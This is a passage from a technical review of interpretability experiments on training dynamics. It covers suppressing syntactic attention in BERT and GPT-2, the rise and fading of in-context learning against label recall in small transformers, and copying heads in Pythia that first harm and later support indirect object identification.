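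The suppressed runs used λ = 0.001. If the strongest attention from "nests" to "builds" is 0.6 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, the pair adds 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 to the loss. A passage with 400 such pairs would add 0.36, which is a lot compared with a prediction loss of about 1.8. Because γ uses the strongest attention in any head, moving the pattern to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty.

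The table gives results at step 100,000, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors. For loss, lower is better.

| Run | λ | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Promoted | negative | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed | 0.001 | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 0.001, then 0 | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

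### Is "necessary" the right word?

The suppressed model scored 0.67 on BLiMP, compared with 0.74 for the normal model and an expected 0.5 for guessing. It therefore kept about 70% of the normal model's margin over chance (17 of 24 points). If everything BLiMP tests required syntactic attention, the suppressed model would have scored near 0.5.

Syntactic attention could still be necessary for part of the test. A model would average 0.67 if it solved a third of the 67 sets perfectly and guessed on the rest, but also if it were somewhat worse at everything. Only the first case would support calling syntactic attention necessary, and only for the two-thirds of the sets on which the model guessed. Results for each set in the permanently suppressed model would help to distinguish the two cases. Chen and colleagues write that certain capabilities depend on syntactic attention, but that the model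 eventually develops other ways to represent some of them.

The suppressed model had not begun to catch up by step 300,000, when it scored 0.62 on BLiMP, compared with 0.75 for the normal model. Both scores have a standard error of 0.05, so the apparent decline from 0.67 may be chance. Suppression weakened grammatical ability within this training budget. *Understanding AI from the Inside* more cautiously describes the result as a delay in the capability, but there is no sign that it was only a delay. For the average BLiMP score, syntactic attention is therefore at most a helpful stepping stone, and the experiment doesn't show that it is required.

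Even "stepping stone" may be the wrong description, because the penalty stayed on throughout training. In the normal models, syntactic attention persisted after grammar improved, so it may be a permanent part of the network. If so, the suppressed model may do worse on BLiMP only because it lacks connections that the normal model uses during the test. Permanent suppression can't distinguish this from a need for syntactic attention during learning, so suppression that ends partway through training is a better test.

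### When the penalty ends

Chen and colleagues trained more models with λ = 0.001 up to a chosen step and λ = 0 afterwards. The effect depended strongly on when λ changed, because suppressed models learned something else in the meantime. Their loss began to drop at around step 6,000, much earlier than in normal training, and for a while it was lower than the normal model's. Chen and colleagues call this drop the onset of an alternative strategy.

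They think this strategy uses the content of more distant words instead of the grammar of nearby ones. To test this, they hid one word in text fragments of different lengths. The suppressed model's predictions improved first for the longest fragments and later for shorter ones. Its attention was also less tied to the nearest words, but this is indirect evidence because attention weights don't reliably measure which words influence a prediction.

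Models released from the penalty before this transition developed syntactic attention sooner than normal, and with a larger jump in the parse score. At step 100,000, the model released at step 3,000 had the lowest loss, 1.75 compared with 1.77 for the normal run. The researchers chose that release point because its loss was the lowest, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit. By step 300,000, both losses were 1.55 and the models no longer differed significantly in quality. But their predictions still differed more than those of two normal runs with different seeds, so the brief penalty had a lasting effect on what the model learned.

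The benefit of brief suppression doesn't show that syntactic attention is a hindering phase. In normal training, the phase doesn't begin until around step 20,000, so a penalty that ends at step 3,000 prevents only what comes before the phase. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns certain associations faster under the penalty, and that these later help it develop syntactic attention.

As suppression lasted longer, the jump in the parse score came later and shrank, until it no longer occurred. No model in these experiments went through the alternative transition and then developed syntactic attention in the usual abrupt way. Models released from suppression after the alternative transition had a significantly higher loss than the normal model, but Chen and colleagues describe the overall damage to quality as limited. That limited damage also counts against a strict reading of "necessary",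 because these models had missed the phase and were no longer under the penalty.

Release during the alternative transition did the most harm on every measure. On BLiMP, models released then did worst on every type of grammatical test except ellipsis, which concerns omitted words. The pattern was the same when the researchers compared all models 50,000 steps after release, so differences in the time left to recover didn't cause it. Chen and colleagues infer that a network is especially vulnerable to changes in training while a breakthrough is under way. However, the learning rate increased until step 10,000, so the size of this effect might depend on the training schedule.

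### Is there a critical period?

A critical period is an early stage in which a learner must acquire something or will find it very hard to acquire later. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they found one. In the main text, they suggest that the alternative transition ends a critical learning period for syntactic attention. In an appendix, they say the term does not fit the suppressed phases, because models learn the behaviour as soon as the penalty ends. In another appendix, they add that the critical period they observed does not hold over longer training.

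These statements are partly about different models. After brief suppression, syntactic attention forms promptly, so the model has not lost the ability to develop it. After long suppression, it fails to form in the usual way, at least up to step 100,000. A falling learning rate is unlikely to be the reason, because the schedule was set for a million steps and a linear decline to zero would have reduced the rate by only about 9% by then.

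Delay alone doesn't seem to make a capability harder for language models to learn. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) delayed a model's exposure to a second language and found no critical-period effect, although people find a second language harder to learn after early childhood. What BERT learned during the delay better explains its impaired grammar. The alternative strategy had already reduced many of the errors that syntactic attention would have reduced, so the model was under less pressure to develop syntactic attention. This explanation fits the timing, but a direct test would have to suppress the alternative strategy as well.

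### What else the penalty damages

A penalty on syntactic attention can damage useful attention of other kinds. Syntactic neighbours are often next to each other, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed model did attend to nearby words less. These words help with word order, fixed phrases and word endings, and some BLiMP pairs may be solvable from such patterns alone. Accuracy could therefore have dropped because the model lost local information, whether or not that information is grammatical.

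The promoted run is a partial control. Its prediction loss was 2.39, much worse than the suppressed model's 2.02, but its BLiMP accuracy was the same as the normal model's. So a penalty can harm the model in general without harming its grammar. But promotion also increases attention to nearby words, so this run doesn't show whether suppression lowered BLiMP by removing syntactic attention or local attention.

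The results at step 300,000 also suggest that the damage was fairly specific to grammar. The suppressed model's GLUE score had recovered to 0.73, one point below the normal model's, while its BLiMP accuracy was still 13 points lower. However, models are trained further before each GLUE task but not before BLiMP. That training may have let the suppressed model rebuild connections that the penalty had suppressed, which could partly explain why only its GLUE score had nearly recovered.

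Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have changed some related factor. Their main reply is that when they moved the jump in the parse score to a different time, BLiMP accuracy still began to rise after it. This makes an unrelated cause less likely, but a factor that changes along with syntactic attention would produce the same pattern. They accept that the cause may be such a factor instead of the attention itself.

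The experiment lacks a matched control that penalises attention between words that are equally far apart but not syntactic neighbours. In "She builds ugly nests near rivers", the verb "builds" and its object "nests" are two places apart. So are "ugly" and "near", which have no direct grammatical link. A control run could penalise pairs like "ugly" and "near", with λ adjusted so that both penalties reduce attention by the same amount. If the BLiMP score fell just as far, the original result would reflect a loss of local attention, but if it stayed at 0.74, the case for syntactic attention would be much stronger.

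The penalty may also block less than it appears to. Şahin and colleagues found that models under a penalty on copying attention could get the same information from a neighbouring position. BERT could get grammatical information indirectly in a similar way. The suppressed model's remaining accuracy would then show only that it can do without direct attention between neighbours, and it might still rely on grammatical information.

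### Why parse scores don't track ability

If syntactic attention supports grammar, one might expect models with more of it to be better at grammar. Chen and colleagues checked this in 25 publicly available BERT models that differ only in their random seeds. The parse score correlated neither with BLiMP accuracy nor with the loss. (They report R² values of −317 and −2,821, which are impossible for an ordinary fitted line, so the numbers are no guide to the strength of the relationship.)

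This doesn't contradict the suppression result. All 25 models had trained normally, and more syntactic attention may not help beyond a certain level. If all 25 were above that level, the differences between them wouldn't affect grammar, and only a model well below it would do worse. Two results from the promoted model support this explanation. Its grammar began to improve before its parse score had levelled off, and its BLiMP accuracy equalled the normal model's at step 100,000 and was only slightly higher at step 300,000 (0.77, compared with 0.75 ± 0.05).

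The parse score may also be a poor measure of how well a model has learned grammar. *Attention Head Specialization* includes a mathematical model in which heads can develop different attention patterns by fitting chance features of the training data, without improving at the task. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used different probes, which reconstruct sentence structure from a model's internal representations, and found that their scores don't explain BLiMP accuracy either.

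Interventions on finished models give mixed results. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), Timkey and Linzen studied four heads in GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They scaled the model's preference so that 1 means it treats the flower as the subject and 0 means the bed. The average was 0.94. It fell to 0.72 when they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, so the model still favoured the right one.

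As a baseline, redirecting four random heads had a larger effect on this measure in 12% of simulations, so the difference was not significant. On a measure that covered all possible next words, random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5%. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model has the same information elsewhere, or that the heads are vestigial and mattered more earlier in training. They could not test the second idea because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints.

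By contrast, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that amplifying three attention heads in Pythia 1B improved BLiMP accuracy on sentences in which a word such as "what" stands far from its usual place, or left accuracy unchanged where it was already near the maximum. These heads therefore influence the finished model's grammatical judgements. The two results concern different models and constructions, and neither shows what would have happened if the heads had never formed.

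### Repeating the suppression in GPT-2

The study closest to a replication of the BLiMP result is by Aoyama and Wilcox. They trained a two-layer GPT-2 with eight heads per layer on 10 billion tokens of web text, with repetition, and applied the same kind of penalty at two strengths.

With λ = 0.001, the parse score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With λ = 0.01, it barely rose. After the point at which syntactic attention normally forms, BLiMP accuracy was highest without a penalty, lower with the weaker penalty, and lowest with the stronger one. This supports the original finding with a different architecture and different data. But a stronger penalty also does more side damage, and this experiment, like the original, had no matched control for that.

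### The same phase and human reading times

For Aoyama and Wilcox, BLiMP was only a check that the penalty worked. Their target capability was the ability to predict how long people take to read each word. People tend to read predictable words faster, so a model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) helps to predict reading times. The researchers measured how much it helps by comparing two regressions:

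fit to reading times = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

Both regressions also included word length and frequency. Earlier work had found that in the Pythia models, this fit improves until about 2 billion tokens into training, then gets worse, even though the models keep getting better at predicting text.

Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that the turning point depends on the formation of specialised heads, both syntactic and induction, and not on the number of tokens. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed when the heads formed. The peak in fit moved with the heads' formation in three of the four collections of reading data, all except MECO, which has known errors. A model without attention layers showed no decline in fit.

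They then tested the cause in two ways, which the table compares.

| | Ablation in trained models | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 with one or two layers, three Pythia models | GPT-2 with two layers |
| Intervention | one head disabled at a time | penalty on syntactic attention or on copying |
| Fit to reading times | no reliable link to the type of head | usually better at the end with the syntactic penalty, mixed with the copying penalty |

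For the ablations, they disabled each head in turn at five checkpoints around the time the specialised heads formed. If these heads were spoiling the fit, disabling the most specialised ones should have improved it most. In one case, the smallest Pythia model at 2 billion tokens, a head's induction score had a correlation of 0.7 with the improvement on one collection of reading data. But this was one of 200 correlations, about ten of which would be significant by chance alone, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The direction of the effect also differed between models. Disabling the more syntactic heads tended to improve the fit in GPT-2 and worsen it in Pythia, and the pattern for induction heads was the reverse.

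Suppression during training had a clearer effect. At both strengths, the syntactic penalty usually produced a better final fit than normal training. On the Natural Stories collection, the normal model's fit declined after the point when the heads normally form. The fit levelled off under the weaker penalty and kept improving under the stronger one. In many other cases, suppression only reduced the decline. The copying penalty made the fit worse on MECO at both strengths, and on Natural Stories at the weaker one.

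Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the specialised heads harm the fit indirectly, because their formation changes what the model learns afterwards in a way that makes it less like a human reader. Results on another collection, Dundee, support this. There, the models with the syntactic penalty fit worse than the normal model around the time of the phase, but their fit declined less and ended up better. If the heads harmed the fit directly, preventing them should have improved it at once.

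On this account, the same early phase hinders the fit to reading times but appears to help grammar. An ablation would not reveal the first effect if the damage lies in later changes to other parts of the network, because disabling the original heads wouldn't undo those changes.

The difference between the two experiments could have other explanations, though. The ablations disabled only one head at a time, so the remaining heads could have compensated, whereas the penalty acted on all of them. Disabling all the specialised heads together would be a fairer comparison. The penalty also made the models worse at grammar or at using context. Since the fit to reading times normally declines as models get better at predicting text, anything that holds back learning might preserve it. A control could use an unrelated penalty that raises the prediction loss by the same amount. If that model fitted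 reading times equally well, the improvement would come from weaker prediction in general rather than from the missing phase.

Another problem with the copying result is that Aoyama and Wilcox measured copying attention on repeated random strings, both to calculate the penalty and to check that it worked. Şahin and colleagues later found that models can learn to avoid the pattern on such strings while still copying in natural text. The near-zero induction scores therefore probably overstate how much copying the penalty removed, although it did have some effect on ordinary text, since it reduced the benefit that the GPT-2 models got from long contexts.

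Aoyama and his co-authors have since studied the timing of induction heads in more detail in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varying the batch size, the context length and the number of repeated token pairs in the data. With very short contexts of 4 to 16 tokens, no induction heads emerged. Changing the data or the context could therefore block the phase without a penalty on attention, but it would also limit what else the model can learn from the text, so a test of reading times would need to control for that too.

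## In-context learning in small transformers: two strategies that share parts

The penalty on BERT's syntactic attention may have had side effects, but in a very small transformer, researchers can set an attention pattern directly. Singh and colleagues did this in 2024 by clamping parts of the network, which means holding them in a chosen state throughout training.

Each prompt contains two labelled images of handwritten characters and a query. The labels are new and random each time, so the network can solve the task only by in-context learning. In the first layer, the induction circuit records each image at the position of its label. In the second layer, it matches the query with these records and copies the matching label to the output.

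### Supplying one job at a time

The researchers built different computations into the model from the first training step. For matching, for example, they fixed all of a second-layer head's attention on the correct label. The table shows how each change affected the abrupt drop in loss. The paper gives lengths in iterations, but each iteration is apparently a single sequence, since a full run used only about a million sequences.

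| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all three jobs | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 sequences |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | the rest of the circuit | almost unchanged |
| Recording | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Copying | recording and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
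| Recording and copying | matching | nearly smooth decline |
| Recording and matching | copying | smooth decline |

A network with less to learn will usually finish sooner, so the shorter drops don't by themselves show that a missing part was slowing the others down. The shape of the loss curve is better evidence, because the loss dropped abruptly when at least two jobs were left to learn and more or less smoothly when only one was. This supports the explanation that the sudden jump comes from gradual changes that depend on each other.

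The full circuit formed later with more image classes or more labels, and clamping also showed which job caused each delay. With the other jobs supplied, more classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the reverse.

Ablating or repairing saved checkpoints can't replace this kind of experiment. When the researchers corrected the matching in each checkpoint of a normal run, the loss still dropped abruptly, so copying itself seemed to develop suddenly. But copying in that run had developed alongside unfinished recording and matching. When the researchers supplied both from the start, copying developed smoothly.

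But clamping all the first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. The researchers suspect that some of these heads normally help the network learn to copy.

All three jobs are permanent parts of the finished circuit, but the direct route from the first layer to the output was only a leftover by the end of training. In this task, no other strategy could replace in-context learning. If the labels stay fixed during training, the network can also memorise them, and in-context learning may then be a temporary phase.

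### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on 1,600 classes of characters, with 20 images per class. Each class kept the same label throughout training, and each prompt included labelled images from the query's class, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it from training.

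In-context learning appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Most runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so its runs were too short to show the decline. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Training on more classes slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to eliminate it. The researchers call the decline the opposite of grokking, because the network goes from a more general strategy to a less general one.

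Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, asked why in-context learning appears at all if it later disappears. They reproduced this pattern in a transformer with two attention layers, trained on 12,800 classes with 20 images each. As in the 2024 study, each prompt had two labelled images and a query, but this time the labels were fixed and the image matching the query was usually a different drawing of the same character.

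In the final, hybrid strategy, the network had stored in its weights which label belonged to the query's class, but could output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. The paper's term for this is context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to label recall. When the label was missing, accuracy was only 0.08% even after a run 16 times as long as the main one, compared with 0.008% for random guessing among 12,800 labels.

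### Telling the two strategies apart

In-context learning and label recall both give the right answer on training prompts, so the researchers built test prompts on which they give different answers. Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26. In each row of the table, the query is an X.

| Prompt | Labelled images shown | In-context learning answers | Label recall answers |
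|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X: 24, Y: 25 | 24 | 24 |
| In-context test | X: 0, Y: 1 | 0 | a guess |
| Recall test | Y: 24, Z: 26 | a guess | 24 |
| Flip test | X: 25, Y: 24 | 25 | 24 |

The flip test swaps the two labels. A network using in-context learning finds the other X and copies the label next to it, 25, while one using label recall ignores the pairing and gives X's usual label, 24. The flip score is the share of answers that follow the pairing in the prompt, so 1 means pure in-context learning and 0 means pure label recall. The researchers compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the prompt, so guessing is 50% accurate on every test.

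In-context learning dominated early in training. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to about 20 million sequences, while the flip score fell from its peak towards 0. By the end, accuracy on the recall test was 98.7%.

### One second layer for both strategies

The two strategies use almost the same second layer. In both, second-layer heads look for a label whose record matches the query and copy that label to the output. The record changes because first-layer heads attend from each label to the image before it during in-context learning, but later attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe the heads then turn the label into a typical representation of its class, but could not verify this directly.

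On this account, the second layer does the same comparison early and late in training, but the result of the flip test changes because the records at the labels change. Early in training, the record at label 25 describes the X that comes before it, so the query X matches 25. Late in training, the record at 25 describes Y, the class that 25 normally stands for, and the record at 24 describes X, so the query matches 24.

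The researchers tested this by swapping weights between checkpoints of the same run. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training. Except for those from the initial plateau, the altered checkpoints behaved much like the originals. Checkpoints from the in-context period still learned in context, even though their second layer now came from a network that relied on label recall.

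In the opposite test, the researchers copied the first layer and the input embedding from one checkpoint into all the later ones. The later checkpoints behaved like the one that had supplied the weights, so the switch between strategies depended on changes in those weights. The network therefore keeps the second-layer circuit after it leaves the phase in which it attends to the previous token.

It matters that the weights came from a single run, because networks can store the same information in different internal directions. If swapping layers between separate runs had failed, that would not have shown that the layers do different jobs. Singh and colleagues (2024) trained the second layer on top of a finished first layer, and it learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same starting weights than when it came from one with different starting weights.

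### Label recall does not need in-context learning

Label recall appears to depend on both layers when the finished network is ablated. Removing the first layer's influence on the records that the second layer matches reduced accuracy on the recall test from 98.7% to 57.5%. Removing its influence on what the second layer copies reduced accuracy to 59.3%. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

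But a one-layer transformer trained on the same data learned label recall just as well. As expected with only one layer, it never developed in-context learning. The finished two-layer network thus depended on its first layer for label recall, even though label recall doesn't require a second layer.

This comparison leaves open whether a two-layer network has to develop in-context learning before label recall. To test this, the researchers kept the ordinary training data but prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. In-context learning did not emerge, but label recall developed on much the same schedule as usual.

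In this setting, label recall forms without the earlier phase of in-context learning, so that phase is not a required stepping stone. The paper also shows no sign that the phase helps, but it compares only one blocked run with one normal run and gives no figure for the delay. A matched control would help to detect a small delay. The relationship is closest to resemblance, since the two strategies share a second layer but label recall does not depend on the earlier phase.

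In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan ask whether early in-context learning could act as a scaffold that speeds up learning in the weights, and leave the question for future research. There was no noticeable speedup in the blocked run, but other tasks may differ.

Ablation was also misleading about individual heads. In the main run, three first-layer heads did the recording for in-context learning, and disabling them in checkpoints from when in-context learning was at its peak reduced performance to chance. But when the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three heads disabled throughout, in-context learning still emerged, only slightly later. Other heads can evidently learn to do the recording when those three are disabled throughout training.

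### Does in-context learning need label recall?

The 2025 paper also claims, more surprisingly, that the earlier strategy depends on the later one. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a network on the usual images but with new random labels in each prompt, so that only in-context learning could succeed. The network stayed for a long time on the plateau where it guesses between the two labels in the prompt, with a loss of about 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2). With fixed labels, in-context learning had nearly peaked after about 3 million sequences. In-context learning therefore formed faster when the network could also solve the task another way.

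They then trained on random labels again, but took the second-layer and output weights from the end of the normal run and held them fixed. The network quickly learned to use the prompt. However, these weights had already been through an in-context phase, so they might have retained something learned during it.

A stricter version of the experiment used weights that had never been through that phase. The researchers trained a network only on prompts like those in the recall test, where in-context learning is useless. They copied its second layer and output weights from different points in training into a new network, and again held them fixed while the rest of that network trained on random labels.

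| Source of the second-layer and output weights | In-context learning on random labels |
|---|---|
| Recall-only run, before about 9.8 million sequences | did not form |
| Recall-only run, from 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | formed |
| Recall-only run, after about 31.5 million sequences | did not form |

The early weights were presumably too undeveloped to help, and the researchers think the late ones had become too specialised for label recall. In another experiment, they took whole networks from the recall-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data, which allow both strategies. In-context learning appeared temporarily in networks taken early in that run but never in those taken later. The label-recall strategy can thus help in-context learning when partly formed but prevents it once fully formed. The paper calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

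An earlier strategy can depend on a later one, here label recall, because parts of label recall form before it dominates the network's answers, much as the quiet features in the addition task formed before the loss fell. The paper also relates the shared parts to a possible link between induction heads and function-vector heads in language models.

### How strong is the dependence?

The experiments show that training for label recall can build a second layer that in-context learning can use, but not that label recall builds this layer alone in normal training. The recall-only run took about 9.8 million sequences to produce a usable second layer, while in-context learning in the normal run was already near its peak after about 3 million. The two strategies probably trained the shared layer together, faster than label recall would have alone.

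Half of a working circuit would probably also help wherever it came from. A useful comparison would supply a second layer from a network that had learned only in-context learning. If that layer worked over a wider range of checkpoints, that would suggest that label recall is just one way to build the shared part.

The 2025 paper's abstract overstates its result when it says that only the simultaneous development of label recall can enable in-context learning in this setup. In the 2024 study, a similar network learned from random labels alone, without label recall, in fewer than a million sequences. That task was easier, with 50 classes and one image per class, so a matching image was always identical to the query. The two networks also encoded positions differently. Label recall is therefore not a general requirement for in-context learning. With many classes and varied images, it looks like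 a helpful stepping stone, and the experiments don't rule out that a longer run on random labels would succeed.

A direct test would block label recall while leaving the ordinary data unchanged. This is difficult because a single layer is enough to learn label recall, so the network can learn it in several ways. Researchers could instead vary the share of prompts with fixed labels. If in-context learning formed sooner as this share rose from zero, that would be better evidence that it depends on label recall than a comparison between all fixed and all random labels.

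### A model with four lists

Singh and colleagues summarised the interaction in an extension of the three-list problem from the 2024 study. In the new version, a network learns four lists of numbers. List a stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, and d for its role in label recall. Lists b and c stand for the parts that both strategies share. The loss is

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

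The stars mark the correct values. A product such as abc is the table of all products that take one number from each list, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, scaled for the size of the table. The first squared error is for in-context learning and the second is for label recall. Because the two errors are multiplied, a low error in either strategy reduces the loss. The constant μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run, and the term with α penalises the network for keeping both a and d.

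The main simulation used μ = α = 0.1. Suppose a strategy's squared error is 1 when its first-layer list is zero. If in-context learning is perfect and d is zero, the loss is (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1. If label recall is perfect and a is zero, the loss is (1 + 0.1) × 0 = 0, so label recall is the better final solution.

In-context learning still comes first because longer lists take longer to learn, and d has 160 numbers while a has only 20. Once a, b and c are nearly correct, the error in label recall counts for only about a tenth as much as before, but it still pushes d towards its correct values. As d grows, the α term drives a back to zero, and in-context learning disappears.

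The researchers built the model to reproduce this rise and fall, so its success in doing so is weak evidence for their explanation. A small setback in label recall that they had not built in is better evidence. In the simulation, label recall briefly got worse just as in-context learning became nearly perfect, and they then found a similar setback in the real transformer's loss on the recall test. The timing in the simulations varied with the starting values, and in some of the 12 runs the lists never left the initial plateau.

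### Making in-context learning last

The model also predicted how to stop in-context learning from disappearing. If μ is zero, perfect in-context learning reduces the loss to zero, so label recall cannot lower it further. In-context learning, the faster strategy, should then persist.

To bring this about in a real network, the researchers looked for what made in-context learning slightly worse than label recall. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas label recall compares the query with a fixed label. They therefore changed the training data so that the matching image in the prompt was always identical to the query image. Each class still had 20 images, so label recall was no easier than before.

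With this change, in-context learning emerged and stayed, and the flip score approached 1. The same change worked in the larger 12-layer setup from the 2023 study, where each prompt has eight labelled images. In-context learning showed no sign of declining during that run, although even without the change it had only partly faded by the end. The data can therefore determine whether in-context learning is a temporary phase or the final strategy.

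### Other small networks and other tasks

Whether in-context learning emerges and lasts depends on the details of the setup. The two-layer network developed it only when it could learn its own representation of positions, not with two other standard ways of encoding them, although larger networks don't have this restriction. With 1,600 classes and five images per class, in-context learning did not emerge. With added feed-forward layers and 12,800 classes of five images each, it faded and then came back, so even a long decline may not be permanent. In the main setup, different random seeds changed the timing but not the general pattern.

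Other researchers have seen in-context learning fade in different networks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a model with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. When in-context learning peaked, the model's weights resembled a hand-built solution that uses a form of gradient descent to adjust its prediction to the examples in the prompt. By the end of training, the weights no longer seemed to implement that method.

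The order of the two strategies isn't fixed either. In the character task, Ku and colleagues found that using a much smaller set of labels made learning in the weights easier, so it came first. When they trained transformers to predict points on sine curves, the networks also relied on their weights first and on the prompt later. In such cases, researchers have to ask again which strategy depends on the other, given the new order. Park and colleagues (2025), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found that changing only the length of the context or the amount of training could change which algorithm dominated. They argue that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that claims about it may not hold in every setting.

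## Choosing the repeated name before the correct one: a component whose effect reverses

In Singh and colleagues' small transformer, one second layer served two strategies in turn. In larger language models, a component can go from harming a task to supporting it. Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin traced such a change in *Copying Before Suppression*, the October 2026 paper that also reported the reversal in the task about starting years. Their main task uses sentences like this one:

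When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the answer is the indirect object of "gave". A model that copies the name it has seen most often will answer "John". Here, the early phase is copying the repeated name, and the target capability is choosing the name that occurs only once.

### Worse than guessing

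Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. Dahiya and Blondin compared the scores of the two names:

logit difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name

This equals the difference between the names' log probabilities, so a value of −0.753 means the repeated name is about 2.1 times as probable as the correct one. Accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive difference, and guessing gives 50%.

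In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, accuracy started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy fell as low as 29.3% in the model with 410 million weights and 36.3% in the model with 1 billion. Over the same period, the smallest model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the loss curve did not reveal that the model was getting worse at this task.

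The dip also occurred in all nine further runs of the smallest model, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights, and the average low point was 27.7%. It occurred with new names and new sentences too. But it concerns only the choice between the two names. At step 2,000, the most probable next token was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

### Disrupting the second "John"

To find out where the wrong preference came from, Dahiya and Blondin used activation patching. They ran the model on a second prompt in which Alice gives the drink, so no name occurs twice. They copied the activations from that run into the run on the original prompt, replacing those at the second "John" in three of the model's 12 layers. They then let the model finish its calculation.

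At step 2,000, the replacement raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, a gain of 0.953. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333, a loss of 4.123. Random activations of the same overall size had almost the same effect, so the change came from removing the original information rather than from adding Alice. The table shows how much random activations changed the logit difference at different positions.

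| Position disrupted | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Correct name | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first mention | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The effect of disrupting a token changes sign during training only for the second mention. The token after the first mention was meant as a control, but by the end of training, disrupting it did as much damage as disrupting the second mention. This token may carry a record of the name before it, which induction heads could use. The control therefore supports the claim that the reversal is specific to the second mention, but not the claim that the later damage is specific to it.

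Disrupting the information at the second "John" raised the logit difference by 0.953 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.123 at the end of training. These figures are not corrected for the effect of comparable random damage. The information looks like an obstacle early in training, but a researcher who tested only the finished model might assume it had always helped. With the information disrupted, the logit difference was close to zero at both times, so most of the change came from how the rest of the network used the information. An ablation result depends on both the component and the rest of the network at that checkpoint, so it cannot be assumed to hold at another.

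The effect also reversed in OLMo 1B, where the same kind of replacement changed the logit difference by +0.045 early in training and −5.137 at the end. But when Dahiya and Blondin disrupted a misleading noun in a test of subject-verb agreement, the effect stayed small and positive throughout training.

### Finding the heads that copy

Next, they looked for the attention heads behind the wrong answers. At each model's low point, they replaced the output of one head at a time. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the probability of the correct name and a stricter score:

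three-name margin = logit of the correct name − the higher of the logits of the repeated name and an unrelated name

The unrelated name does not occur in the prompt. It guards against changes that lower "John" but make some other wrong name more likely.

Dahiya and Blondin fixed the set of heads before measuring the effects they report, and used different names and sentence frames for the final test. Testing heads on the prompts used to choose them would have exaggerated their effect, because some heads would have qualified by chance.

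For the final test, they replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at once, using each head's average output over many prompts in which no name was repeated. They used an average because an output from a single prompt could have carried information about that prompt's names. The first two columns of results show the improvement.

| Model | Heads | Logit difference | Three-name margin | Repeated name's logit | Substituted name's logit |
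|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | +0.501 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 160M, trained separately | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | +0.115 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| 410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | +0.226 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | +0.139 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

The improvement in logit difference was statistically significant in all four models. The improvement in the three-name margin was not clearly above zero in the separately trained model or the largest one when the analysis allowed for variation between sentence frames. In the model with 410 million weights, the gain of 0.285 is only about two fifths of the deficit at the low point, so other components probably contribute to the wrong answers there.

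As a control, the researchers built 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, with similar attention patterns and outputs. In the official 160-million-weight model, replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.092 on a new set of prompts, while replacing the best control set improved it by 0.056. In the separately trained model, the improvements were 0.319 and 0.316, so the evidence that these particular heads matter is much weaker there.

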